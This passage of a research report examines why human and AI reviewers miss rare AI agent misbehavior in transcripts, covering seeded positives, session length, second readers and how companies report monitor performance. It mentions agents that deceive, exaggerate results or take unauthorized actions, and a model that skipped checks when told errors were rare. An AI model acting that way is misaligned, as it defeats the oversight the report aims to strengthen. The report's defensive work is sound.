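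Sessions in *SWE-chat* average about 10 user prompts and 59 tool calls (actions such as running a command or editing a file). A reviewer who spent two minutes on such a session would have less than two seconds for each prompt or action. Reading a session thoroughly takes far longer than inspecting a display of 12 objects, so the reviewer has a strong reason to stop early.

Longer sessions should also raise a reviewer's criterion for objecting, because every action is another chance for a false alarm. A reviewer who judges 59 actions separately and wrongly objects to 1% of harmless ones would report 45% of harmless sessions. To report only 1% of harmless sessions, the reviewer could object to only about 0.017% of harmless actions. If the reviewer's d′ for single actions is 4, this stricter criterion would raise the miss rate for a single bad action from about 5% to 34%. The calculation assumes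 that the actions provide independent evidence, which is unlikely in a real session, but the effect should still be in the same direction.

**Skimming.** A target's color or shape may draw the eye in a picture, but a harmful command in a log looks much like the harmless ones around it until someone reads it. Skimming is a form of early quitting, and it also leaves the reviewer with weaker evidence about the parts they did cover. To minimize errors when targets are rare, a reviewer with weaker evidence needs a higher criterion. At 1% prevalence, with misses and false alarms weighted equally, the best c rises from 1.84 to 3.06 as d′ falls from 2.5 to 1.5.

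**Evidence spread over many turns.** A gun in an X-ray is in one place, but the evidence of misbehavior in a transcript can be spread over several messages. A forbidden action may look harmless to a reviewer who has forgotten the instruction against it. That reviewer has little evidence of misbehavior, so is again more likely to answer "no". Spread-out evidence doesn't give reviewers a reason to stop sooner, but it makes them more likely to miss misbehavior if they do. Someone who reads a random half of the messages will see a single incriminating message half the time, but will see both of two necessary messages only about a quarter of the time.

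In most image experiments, people know what they are looking for, but audit reviewers may have to recognize a kind of misbehavior that nobody has described to them. The results from the airport security game suggest that reviewers would require more evidence before flagging an unfamiliar kind. Prevalence-induced concept change could instead lead them to require less evidence for a vague category such as "deceptive".

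The effect on the quitting threshold could also go either way. One reviewer might read for longer, trying to think of everything, while another might stop as soon as the transcript feels familiar, because a search for "anything wrong" is never complete. A more specific question may help. When Fox and colleagues had AI models list the facts established in a consultation and then check the note for each one, the models detected 24.6% of omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of complete notes. The best judge that assessed a note as a whole detected 8.3% of omissions, with 6.5% false alarms. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a list helps people who read transcripts.

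**Self-paced reading.** Airport screeners often have only a few seconds for each bag, while a reviewer can usually go back and reread. This freedom helps only if reviewers use it to slow down and set a higher quitting threshold. People in many laboratory searches also decided for themselves when to stop, and they stopped sooner when targets were rare. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* could take more time as well, but they often missed defects after a short check.

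**Reviewers get little feedback.** Experiments with and without feedback suggest that their criterion should therefore rise less than in most image searches, and may even fall. But a searcher who never hears about a miss has little reason to raise the quitting threshold and look longer next time.

Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks. The share of silent defects that participants caught then rose from 28% to 51%, although their confidence hardly changed. Practice could explain part of the improvement, since everyone had already done three tasks before seeing their results.

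Feedback requires transcripts with known answers, which are scarce. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, created the *MALT* dataset (2025) to address the lack of public collections of realistic agent misbehavior with reliable labels. It contains 10,919 agent transcripts, including some in which researchers prompted the misbehavior.

### When an AI does the checking

AI judges can also look less carefully when they expect few errors. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check 40 short financial briefs, each containing nine figures that the model could look up one line at a time. Twelve of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true error rate of 30%, the model missed no errors. When they gave a rate of 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 briefs and missed nine of the 12 errors. Adding a warning to treat the stated rate as unverified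 reduced the misses only to seven. In all three versions, the model corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so the false expectation lowered its quitting threshold and left its criterion unchanged. The instructions also set a penalty for each lookup and each missed error, and at a 3% error rate the penalty for a full check outweighed the expected penalty for the errors it would prevent. The experiment tested only one model and varied the stated error rate rather than the actual one, so it does not show that AI judges have the low-prevalence effect found in people. It suggests that an audit team should be careful about telling an AI judge that misbehavior is rare, at least when the judge can choose how much of a transcript to open.

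## Trials of seeded positives

If people miss targets because targets are rare, one remedy is to make targets more common. An audit team can do this by planting known cases of misbehavior among the conversations it has collected. These seeded positives make reviewers encounter misbehavior more often, and the team can count how many of them the reviewers find. Many airports already do this with their baggage screeners.

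### Fictional weapons in real bags

The airport version, threat image projection, runs during ordinary screening. The software picks a passenger's bag at random, chooses a threat from a library of X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs, and sets the threat's position and angle in the bag. It then merges the two images, adjusting the threat's color and brightness to allow for overlapping objects. The screener sees a bag that seems to contain a weapon, and if they report it, they learn at once that it was fictional. The software records each hit or miss and calculates each screener's hit rate.

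Airports use the system to make sure screeners see threats often enough and to measure how well each screener performs. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before returning to work. In the United States, GAO found that individual airports had not sent complete results to the TSA's national database, which limited the TSA's ability to use them for training. The TSA issued new procedures in October 2016.

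Some evidence suggests that the system helps screeners find threats. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that had not, and screeners found the work more engaging. But airports that adopt it may also differ from the rest in other ways, and outsiders cannot check the American results because the performance data are classified.

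The system also depends on fictional threats looking real. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) first interviewed nine screeners. Five said the software sometimes put a threat in an odd position, such as passing through the heel of a shoe. Four mentioned threats in places no attacker would choose, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The researchers then had 51 screeners at a European airport rate 600 of its projected images, with at least 12 rating each one.

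The screeners judged that the threat was badly placed or badly angled in 24% of the images and that the scenario was implausible in 26%. They found at least one of these faults in 34% of all images, 8% of those with the threat inside a bag, and 65% of those with the threat among loose items in a tray. Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend putting more of the threats in bags but keeping some in trays, because screeners might otherwise stop paying attention to trays.

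Unrealistic threats should be easier to find, so the airport's hit rate of 88% probably overstates how many real weapons its screeners would catch. If they found every unrealistic threat, they found about 82% of the realistic ones. The ratings may miss some faults, since screeners could report only what they consciously noticed and few of them had seen a real bomb on an X-ray. The hit rate is still useful for comparing screeners, because those who find more projected threats also do better on a certification test.

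### Bursts of common targets

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a 2007 test of seeding by Wolfe and colleagues, who used a laboratory version of baggage screening. People practiced on 300 images, half with a target, then searched 1,000 images, 2% with a target, without feedback. At ten points during the search, the experimenters inserted a burst of 40 images, half with a target, and told people after each of these images whether they had been right.

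With the bursts, people did not miss a larger share of targets in the 2% images than in the 50% images. But they gave more false alarms and their d′ stayed about the same, so the bursts had mainly lowered their decision criterion.

Wolfe's group tried several other remedies in the same study, and Peltier and Becker write that only the bursts improved detection of rare targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a second, partial success in the study. When people were looking for any tool, frequently seeing one kind helped them find a rare kind. But seeing a water bottle in 44% of images did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%.

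Caruso and colleagues suggest that the effect of a burst continues after it ends because people get feedback only during bursts, so they use them to judge how common targets are and keep expecting targets afterwards. Schwark and colleagues produced a similar effect by falsely telling searchers that some of their correct "nothing here" answers had been misses, which made the searchers more willing to report rare targets. An audit team should not copy this method, because false corrections would teach reviewers the wrong definition of misbehavior.

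Bursts also made cytologists and newly trained airport screeners more willing to report targets, and raised d′ in both groups. However, the effect wears off within a few dozen images. If the same is true of transcripts, which is an inference, a reviewer who spends two minutes on each conversation would benefit from a burst for only an hour or two.

### Known targets scattered through a search

An alternative is to spread trials with known targets, called probes, through the whole task. Becker, Rodriguez and two colleagues tested probes in four experiments, published in January 2026 as *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

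In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls. Each student searched two sets of 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. One of the sets also included 50 extra trials. For about half the students, the extra trials formed a single block in the middle of the set, and half of those trials contained a T. For the other students, all 50 extra trials contained a T and appeared at random points. After every extra trial, the program showed whether a T had been present and circled it if so. Both arrangements raised the hit rate on the original displays, with no clear difference between them. False alarms stayed at about 2% or less.

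The third experiment tracked the eyes of 32 students as they searched for two letters, T and O, each present in 10% of displays. Probes raised the hit rate from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms. With or without probes, the students looked at about 16 or 17 of the 24 items before answering "nothing here". But with probes, they looked earlier at items that resembled the letter they had often seen in probes. The share of targets they missed without looking at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, which accounts for most of the improvement.

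The lack of extra false alarms is weak evidence that the students had improved at finding targets rather than just become more willing to answer "yes". False alarms averaged about 1% in the first experiment. At that rate, a change in criterion large enough to raise hits from 68.0% to 75.6% would raise false alarms only to about 1.8%, which a small experiment could easily miss. The researchers could not calculate d′ because false alarms were so rare. The eye movements are better evidence that the students had improved.

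Probes helped only with the kind of target they contained. In the second experiment, 160 students searched for both letters, and the researchers varied how many of the 50 probes contained each one. The more often a letter appeared in the probes, the more the students improved at finding it. When every probe contained the same letter, students improved most at finding that letter and not at all at finding the other.

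In the experiments without eye tracking, students also took 5% to 8% longer to answer "nothing here" when the set included probes, so they may have raised their quitting threshold. But a longer search should have helped them find both letters, including the one that never appeared in a probe. The researchers conclude that guidance toward familiar features explains most of the benefit.

This explanation makes it harder to apply the result to transcripts. Misbehavior seldom stands out visually in a transcript, so seeds might not guide reviewers' attention the way they guided the students' eyes. Seeds could still make reviewers read longer or flag a transcript on less evidence, but nobody has tested this.

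The last experiment gave 81 students probes either with or without feedback. The overall hit rate rose from 68.7% without probes to 74.4% with them. The group with feedback did better on average, but it did not gain significantly more from the probes, so these students may simply have been better searchers. Feedback may matter more for rarely seeded targets, since only the group with feedback improved on the letter that appeared in 20% of probes. Students without feedback also missed about 30% of the probes, and an overlooked probe can't make targets seem more common.

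### Catch trials in simulated breast screening

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) asked whether seeding could replace a second reader. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. If only one person read each mammogram, the time saved could go to reading catch trials, which are extra images that always contain a target. Chen and Howe hoped this would raise d′ without increasing the number of images each person read, and planned a clinical trial if it did.

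The experimenters compared double reading with catch trials, using volunteers and artificial images. A target appeared in 4% of the images under double reading, and catch trials raised that share to 44%. The volunteers were told about the catch trials, because a clinic could not deceive its radiologists. In the first experiment, the target was a faint T on a noisy background. In the second, it was a disk with a blurred edge, which represented a malignant tumor, and volunteers had to ignore disks with sharp edges.

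Catch trials probably raised the hit rate in both experiments, with odds of about nine to one in each. They may also have raised d′ in the search for the T. But with the disks, false alarms almost tripled to about 20%, and d′ did not improve. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

Each experiment had only seven pairs of first readers, and the two systems settled doubtful cases differently. Under double reading, a single reviewer ruled on any image that only one reader had marked. With catch trials, a mark counted if either of two reviewers accepted it, so a false alarm had two chances to be accepted. Some of the extra false alarms may therefore have come from this rule rather than from the catch trials.

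Differences in target difficulty could reconcile these results with the probe experiments. When people can easily tell a T from an L, they can become more willing to answer "yes" without making many mistakes. When targets and harmless items look alike, that willingness produces many false alarms. A conversation in which an AI exaggerates its results is probably hard to tell from a harmless one, more like the blurred disk than the letter T. If so, a team that seeds an audit should expect more false alarms and allow time to check them.

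### An experiment with paid labelers

Most seeding experiments have measured individual searchers, but companies often collect several labels for each item and combine them. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied how rarity affects these combined labels and how to correct the errors. Participants had to pick out blast cells, a possible sign of leukemia, from photographs of white blood cells.

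They first reanalyzed two earlier experiments with 39 and 57 students. The students knew what share of the cells were blast cells but received no feedback during the main task. For each photograph, they drew seven students' answers at random and took the majority answer. In most conditions, the majority missed fewer blast cells than an individual. But when only 10% of the photographs showed blast cells, individuals missed 51.1% of them and the majority missed more.

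If three people each recognize a target with probability p, independently of one another, a majority of them recognizes it with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). This is higher than p if p is above one half, and lower if p is below it. The difference is greater in larger groups.

| Misses by each person | Misses by a majority of three | Misses by a majority of seven |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | 13% |
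| 51.1% | 51.6% | 52.4% |
| 70% | 78% | 87% |

In practice, answers are correlated because some targets are hard for everyone. If most reviewers in an audit would pass a subtle case as harmless, they will probably pass it in a vote too, however many take part.

Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small prizes by labeling medical images. A third of the images were "gold-standard" images, for which the platform knew the answer and gave feedback. The other two thirds stood in for the images a client would want labeled, and 20% of these showed blast cells. The researchers set the share of blast cells among the gold-standard images to either 20% or 50%. They also had some people answer yes or no and others use a slider to give the probability that the image showed a blast cell.

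When 20% of the feedback items were blast cells, individuals missed about 35% to 40% of the blast cells in the other images and gave false alarms on about 10% to 15% of the normal ones. When half the feedback items were blast cells, misses fell and false alarms rose, bringing the two error rates much closer together. This change raised the share of blast cells among all the images people saw only from 20% to 30%.

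Both groups received feedback, so feedback alone can't explain the difference, but the prizes might, because they depended on the feedback items. Someone who always answered "no" would score 80% on the unbalanced items but only 50% on the balanced ones. People may therefore have reported more blast cells to improve their chances of a prize, rather than because they had come to expect more of them.

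Asking people for probabilities did little to reduce individual misses, but it made combined labels more accurate when the feedback items were unbalanced. A group of nine who voted yes or no missed 28% of blast cells, and averaging nine people's probabilities missed clearly fewer. Voting loses information about how sure each person is. If four people put the probability at 90% and five put it at 40%, the group votes "no" even though the average probability is 62%.

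The researchers also corrected the probabilities after collecting them. They used the feedback items, for which they knew the answers, to fit this formula:

ln[f / (1 − f)] = α × ln[p / (1 − p)] + β

Here p is the original probability and f the corrected one. A positive β shifts every answer toward "yes", and an α above 1 makes answers more extreme. For example, if α is 1 and β is 1.1, the odds triple and a probability of 30% becomes 56%, which counts as a "yes" at a 50% cut-off.

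When the feedback items were unbalanced, correcting each person's answers separately raised the individual miss rate to about 58% and lowered the false alarm rate to about 3%. The researchers say that the individual correction can be unstable when each person has seen few feedback items. Someone who labeled the minimum of 200 images would have seen about 67 feedback items, of which only about 13 showed blast cells. Another, simpler reason may be that when targets are rare, a person who is unsure but well calibrated should seldom give a probability above 50%.

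Correcting the average of nine people's answers worked much better. The averages had been too low, since about three quarters of the images with an average between 29% and 43% showed blast cells. After this correction, the labels missed about 9% of blast cells, and the false alarm rate was still about 3%. The researchers had already corrected each person's answers, so it is unclear how well correcting the average would work alone.

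Errors in the labels also carried over to image classifiers trained on them. A classifier trained on the yes-or-no labels from the unbalanced condition missed 24% of blast cells in new images, close to the 28% missed in those labels. In that condition, classifiers trained on the fully corrected labels missed the fewest blast cells.

An audit team could ask its reviewers for probabilities with little extra work, but nine readings of every transcript would take a lot of reviewer time. Fitting the correction also requires many transcripts with known answers. These results all come from one kind of image, and targets were far more common than they are in most audits, so applying the results to transcripts is an inference.

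### Adding seeds to an audit

Suppose a team plans to review 2,000 conversations, of which 0.1%, or two, contain misbehavior. It adds 40 seeded positives, so reviewers read 2,040 conversations with 42 targets. This raises the prevalence reviewers experience from 0.1% to about 2% and adds an hour and 20 minutes to about 67 hours of reading.

Even with a twentyfold increase, reviewers would encounter only about one seed every 100 minutes. In most of the experiments, targets were far more common than that once the researchers had added seeds.

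| Experiment | Prevalence without seeds | Prevalence with seeds | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursts in baggage images (2007) | 2% | 16% | Rose |
| Scattered probes, one letter | 10% | 25% | No clear change |
| Scattered probes, two letters | 20% | 40% | No clear change |
| Catch trials, blurred disks | 4% | 44% | Almost tripled |
| Balanced feedback items, blood cells | 20% | 30% | Rose |

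The team would have to add 664 seeds to reach a prevalence of even 25%, and reading them would take 22 hours. Forty seeds would raise prevalence to only about 2%, which some laboratory studies used as their rare condition, so reviewers might continue to miss many targets. Detection might still improve somewhat compared with a prevalence of 0.1%, but no experiment has tested such a small addition. The seeds are more dependable as a way to measure the hit rate.

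If reviewers find 28 of the 40 seeds, their measured hit rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 82%. More seeds would narrow the interval.

| Seeds | Experienced prevalence | 95% interval if reviewers find 70% | Extra reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6% | 40% to 89% | 20 minutes |
| 40 | 2.1% | 55% to 82% | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| 80 | 3.9% | 59% to 79% | 2 hours 40 minutes |
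| 320 | 13.9% | 65% to 75% | 10 hours 40 minutes |

The team can use the hit rate to interpret a clean result. If reviewers caught every case and found no real misbehavior in the 2,000 conversations, the team could rule out a prevalence above 0.15% with 95% confidence. The limit rises to 0.21% with a hit rate of 70%, and to 0.27% with a hit rate of 55%, the low end of the interval. These limits assume that reviewers find real cases as often as they find seeded ones.

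**Matching the seeds to the misbehavior.** Detection did not improve for a letter that never appeared in a probe, so a team that seeds only one kind of misbehavior should not expect its reviewers to get better at finding other kinds. The team also would not learn how often reviewers catch those other kinds. If 40 seeds are split evenly among four kinds, each gets only ten, and finding seven of ten is compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from 40% to 89%. The team would need about 80 seeds per kind, or 320 in all, to measure each hit rate to within about ten percentage points.

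Seeding varied examples from one broad category might help reviewers find others in that category, just as tools that appeared often helped people find a rare tool in a 2007 study. The researchers who tested probes think this is possible but say it needs further study. A team can't plant a kind of misbehavior it hasn't thought of, so seeding can't be used to measure how well reviewers would notice a kind that nobody foresaw.

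Reviewers can know that an audit contains seeds, as airport screeners do, but they should not be able to tell which transcripts are seeds, or they may learn to spot the seeds instead of the misbehavior. The team can add harmless transcripts from the same source as the seeds, so that an unusual style does not give the seeds away. It should also scatter the seeds at irregular intervals and across every kind of conversation, including kinds where a seed is harder to hide. Spreading seeds through a shift also lets the team see whether the hit rate falls late in the shift, which a single block would not.

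Once a reviewer has answered, whoever handles escalations needs to know that the case was a seed, or they may investigate an incident that never happened. The team can also tell reviewers which seeds they missed. In the road-hazard experiment, this kind of feedback led to fewer misses than full feedback.

Seeds used to teach reviewers are less suitable for measuring their hit rate, because reviewers may remember them. Epping and colleagues recommend using one set of known items for feedback and a separate set for measurement, with targets as common in the measurement set as in real work. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a measurement set with 40 targets would need 40,000 conversations, or more than 1,300 hours of reading, so most teams will have to measure the hit rate at a higher prevalence. If they then stop seeding, reviewers may miss a larger share of targets than the measurement suggests.

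**Removing seeds from the results.** Suppose reviewers find 28 of the 40 seeds and one real case. If the team forgets to remove the seeds, it will report 29 cases in 2,040 conversations, or 1.4%, which is 14 times the true rate. It has to subtract the 28 found seeds from the cases and all 40 seeds from the conversations, which leaves one case in 2,000, or 0.05%. Dividing by the 70% hit rate gives an estimate of about 0.07%, although an estimate based on a single case is very imprecise.

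### Reporting how often reviewers catch known cases

According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI already test one part of their internal monitoring, the AI monitors, on constructed transcripts that contain harmful actions. These monitors read records of what AI agents do inside the company, and people examine what the monitors flag. GovAI, an AI governance research institute, knows of no other companies that have published information about this kind of monitoring.

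GovAI argues that outsiders can't judge the whole process from what Anthropic and OpenAI publish. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag constructed transcripts, but not how many of the flagged transcripts pass later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. If employees notice only obvious cases, this result is little evidence that the monitor catches subtle misbehavior.

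GovAI recommends that companies report what share of constructed transcripts reach human review and what share of those the reviewers escalate. It also asks them to report how much of their agents' activity they monitor and how long detection takes, and to make sure constructed transcripts resemble real attacks.

The human stage can matter as much as the automated ones. Suppose monitors flag 90% of constructed transcripts, later filters keep 80% of those, and reviewers escalate 70% of what they receive. The whole process then catches only about half of the transcripts, but a company that published only the first figure would report 90%.

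Companies should also report how common constructed transcripts were among the ones reviewers read, since the share that reviewers escalate may depend on it.

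## Trials of shorter sessions, second reviewers and changed instructions

Some remedies change reviewers' working conditions instead of seeding the material they read. The oldest of these, already standard in airports, is to limit how long anyone works without a break.

### The drop after half an hour

During the Second World War, British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar screens. The psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study the problem in 1943, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. The air force found that operators detected fewer submarines after about 30 minutes, and fewer aircraft after about 45. Mackworth then reproduced the decline by having observers watch the hand of a special clock for two hours and report when it jumped two positions instead of one. They also began to miss more of these jumps after half an hour, and Mackworth recommended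 shifts of at most 30 minutes for work that needs constant watching.

This decline over time is called the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, report that a half-hour break, a telephone call during the task or information about how well they were doing reduced or removed the decline in Mackworth's observers. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. According to *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*, later researchers found that the decline can begin within five minutes in demanding tasks.

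Time on task and rarity are separate causes, but both can make a searcher demand more evidence before reporting a target. In one experiment that Klein and Feltmate review, people saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report any row in which one disk was slightly larger. These targets made up between 2% and 36% of the rows. As the session went on, people demanded more evidence, especially when targets were rare, while their d′ stayed the same. Other experiments found a fall in d′, and researchers have disagreed about this since 1963. The dispute is hard to settle because someone whose attention lapses for a minute reports nothing, which looks in the data like a stricter criterion combined with a lower d′.

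Regulators have nevertheless set limits on session length. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2016), which covers airport security, people who screen cabin baggage should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes, then take at least 10 minutes away from them. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) cites British guidance that calls for a break every 10 to 15 minutes in cervical screening.

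There is little evidence for such limits. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) point out that no clear data support the 20-minute rule. They gave airport screeners an hour of simulated baggage images, and performance did not fall in either the group that took breaks or the group that worked straight through.

### Two hundred mammograms without a break

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in a medical database, but only four observed people doing their real work. Their own study used mammograms from 1,069,566 women in England, which 360 specialists read as part of ordinary screening. The software recorded the time of every decision, so the researchers could count how many cases a reader had judged since their last pause of 20 minutes or more.

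The share of women in whom readers detected cancer did not change significantly across 200 consecutive cases, which took most readers more than two hours. Their average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55. They also recalled fewer women for further tests, and nearly all of the reduction was among healthy women.

The data came from a trial in which some pairs of readers worked through the same cases in opposite orders. Both readers in these pairs recalled fewer women as they went on, so harder cases at the start of a session do not explain the decline. The decline also appeared when the researchers compared only sessions of at least a given length, so it did not arise because quick, confident readers chose longer sessions.

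Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, analyzed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists in Norway and found a small drop in detections.

| Cases since the last break | Women recalled, England | False-alarm rate, Norway | Hit rate, Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start (England) or 10 (Norway) | 4.66% | 5.2% | 88.6% |
| 40 | 3.99% | 4.9% | 88.0% |
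| 100 | 3.69% | 4.5% | 86.9% |
| 200 | 3.24% | 3.8% | 84.8% |

The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions do. Over 200 cases, the English estimate implies that readers found about 8% fewer cancers at the end than at the start, with an interval from about 21% fewer to 3% more. In Norway, the number of cancers found per 1,000 readings fell by 10% between the 10th case and the 200th. The English result is therefore compatible with both no loss and a loss as large as Norway's.

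In the Norwegian figures, d′ is about 2.8 at both the 10th and the 200th case, although tiredness should make readers worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue. The criterion c rose from 0.21 to 0.37 between those cases. The absolute hit rates are too high because Backmann and colleagues counted a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist had reported it. Radiologists could also change the order of their cases, so some of the decline may come from which cases they left until last.

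Backmann and colleagues suggest that the low-prevalence effect may partly explain the decline. A radiologist who has just passed 150 healthy women expects the next one to be healthy. On this account, a break helps because it both rests the reader and interrupts the run of negatives. Readers in England became more willing to recall women after a break, though less willing than at the start of a working day.

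In a smaller test, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, followed airport baggage screeners for four months. One group worked in 20-minute sessions, while the other could work for up to an hour and stop when they chose. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues report that the two groups found the same share of projected threats, and that screeners felt more engaged when they could decide when to stop. With only 22 screeners, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. Performance declined over time when bags arrived at a high rate. The research organization CASRA (2023) concludes from the study that sessions of 30 to 40 minutes seem feasible if screeners can stop early when their concentration fades.

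### Brief signals and lasting images

An observer who misses the brief jump of a clock hand can't see it again, but a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on, so a radiologist whose attention lapses can look again. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* also stresses this difference. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues add that radiologists choose their own breaks and care about finding disease, both of which may protect them from the decrement.

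A stored transcript is like a mammogram in these respects, which suggests, though only by inference, that the breast-screening results are probably a better guide to auditing stored transcripts than the radar results are. Someone who watches an AI agent work in real time is closer to the radar operator.

The comparison also has limits. At two minutes each, 200 conversations would take almost seven hours, and a reviewer would finish only about 60 in two hours. Reviewers also have to remember earlier instructions as they read a transcript, which may be more tiring than looking at an image. A strict daily quota would give them much less control over their pace, and might create conditions similar to the high bag rates at which airport screeners' performance did decline.

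Even if the Norwegian figures carried over exactly, shorter sessions would help reviewers find few extra targets. In the example of 100,000 conversations with 100 targets, reviewers who always worked as they did at the 10th case would find about four more targets than reviewers who always worked as they did at the 200th. They would also report about 1,400 more harmless conversations. The low-prevalence effect in the 2005 baggage experiment was 23 percentage points, about six times the difference in targets found here. The evidence gives an audit team more reason to let reviewers stop when their concentration fades than to impose a 20-minute limit.

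### A second reader

If two reviewers each independently find 70% of targets, together they find 91%. A third would raise that to 97.3%. These figures assume that one reviewer's report is enough to flag a target, but a majority vote can lose targets that most reviewers miss. False alarms also accumulate, so two reviewers who each wrongly report 1% of harmless conversations will together wrongly report almost 2%.

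A second reviewer adds much less when both reviewers share a bias. Suppose that 20% of targets are so subtle that nobody would report them, and that each reviewer finds 87.5% of the rest. Each reviewer then finds 70% of all targets, but two together find only 79%, and no number of reviewers can find more than 80%. Rarity could create this kind of bias. For example, reviewers might all demand strong evidence and pass the same weak cases, or all skim the end of long logs and miss what happens there.

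Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, measured how often misses repeat by showing people the same displays twice. If misses are random, the share of targets missed both times should equal the two miss rates multiplied together. If misses depend on the display, a target missed once should be missed again. Misses of clearly visible letters were mostly random. With faint letters on a noisy background, some misses were random and others repeated. A second look is therefore good at recovering missed targets that are clearly visible, but less good at recovering faint ones.

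An audit team could adapt the method to seeded positives by giving the same seeds to two reviewers. If M₁ and M₂ are their miss rates and B is the share that both miss, then the share that neither would ever find is roughly:

(B − M₁M₂) / (1 − M₁ − M₂ + B)

Two reviewers who each miss 30% of the seeds should miss 9% in common if their errors are independent. If they miss 20% in common, the formula gives 0.11 / 0.60, which means that a second reading by similar people would not recover about 18% of targets.

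People may also put in less effort when they know that someone else will check the same item. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, tested this with simulated mammograms in which people looked for a letter E and had to ignore Fs. A tenth of the images contained an E. The images were blurred, and participants used the mouse to sharpen small parts of them, so Cymek could record where they looked and for how long.

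In the first experiment, neither partner saw the other's marks. People working alone found 39.8% of the targets, and pairs found 70.9%. Two people searching independently at the solo rate would find about 64%. The pairs did better because their members individually found somewhat more than the solo searchers, although this difference was not significant. Given what each member found, the pairs did about as well as independent searchers would. Pairs also averaged 3.0 false alarms in 320 images, compared with 1.6 for people alone.

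In the second experiment, second readers saw marks that supposedly came from the first reader but were scripted to be correct. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first readers, and gave far fewer false alarms. In the last quarter of the task, the script left all nine targets unmarked. Second readers found 34% of these, close to the 36% that solo searchers found, so seeing a partner's marks did not clearly make them worse than someone working alone. Pairs still found 67%.

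An earlier experiment that Cymek describes is closer to an audit, because people checked a document for errors. When a highly reliable person had already reviewed it, the next person spent less time and missed more errors. This did not happen when the first reviewer was less reliable. If the same effect occurs with transcripts, a second reviewer should read them without seeing the first reviewer's labels, particularly when the first reviewer has a good reputation.

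Researchers disagree about whether double reading reduces the low-prevalence effect. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, cite Wolfe's 2007 baggage study as evidence that it does, but *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites the same study for the opposite conclusion. Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as a reduction. If one person misses 10% of common targets and 30% of rare ones, two people working independently will both miss 1% of common targets and 9% of rare ones. The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to eight, but the miss rate for rare targets rises from three times the rate for common ones to nine times.

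Results from hospitals also conflict. Cymek cites mammography studies in which double reading found slightly more cancers, found no more, or produced enough false alarms to outweigh the benefit. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) covers 46 studies, with discrepancy rates between readings ranging from 0.4% to 22%. Reports changed most often when the second reader was a specialist in the relevant area, which suggests that a second reviewer with different expertise may add more than one with the same expertise.

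An audit team might do better to read new conversations than to read the same ones twice. Suppose a team has time for 2,000 readings, prevalence is 0.1% and each reviewer finds 70% of targets. Reading 2,000 conversations once should find 1.4 targets on average, while reading 1,000 conversations twice should find 0.9, even if the two readings are fully independent. If the reviewers found no targets, the team could rule out a prevalence above 0.21% in the first case, but only above 0.33% in the second. Double reading makes more sense when the number of conversations is fixed, as in a queue of flagged transcripts or the answer key for a classifier.

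Two reviewers could also divide the search. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites an experiment by Menneer and colleagues in which people missed fewer rare targets when each person looked for a different type instead of everyone looking for all types. In an audit, one reviewer might look only for deception and another only for actions the user had not authorized. Nobody seems to have tried this with transcripts.

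### Asking which item looks most like a target

Taylor and colleagues removed the "nothing here" answer. In the three experiments of *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, with 41, 40 and 44 adults, people picked the item most similar to a target in every display, whether or not a target was present. The same displays produced a strong low-prevalence effect with ordinary instructions, but the researchers could not detect one when people were asked to pick the most similar item.

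Screeners could not use this method on its own, because they would pick something from every bag and someone would still have to decide whether each pick was a real target. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that when Gillies and Kosovicheva added that decision as a second step, the low-prevalence effect returned. People can apparently pick out a rare target and then decide it isn't one, which fits the idea that they require more evidence when targets are rare.

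An audit team could ask reviewers to choose the most suspicious conversation in each batch of 20 and pass it to a colleague. At a prevalence of 0.1%, about 2% of batches would contain a target. Even if reviewers always chose correctly, only about 2% of the conversations the colleague saw would be targets. That is 20 times the original prevalence, but still low enough to cause many misses in laboratory experiments. The idea is untested, and comparing 20 conversations is much harder than comparing 12 letters.

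### Making people slow down

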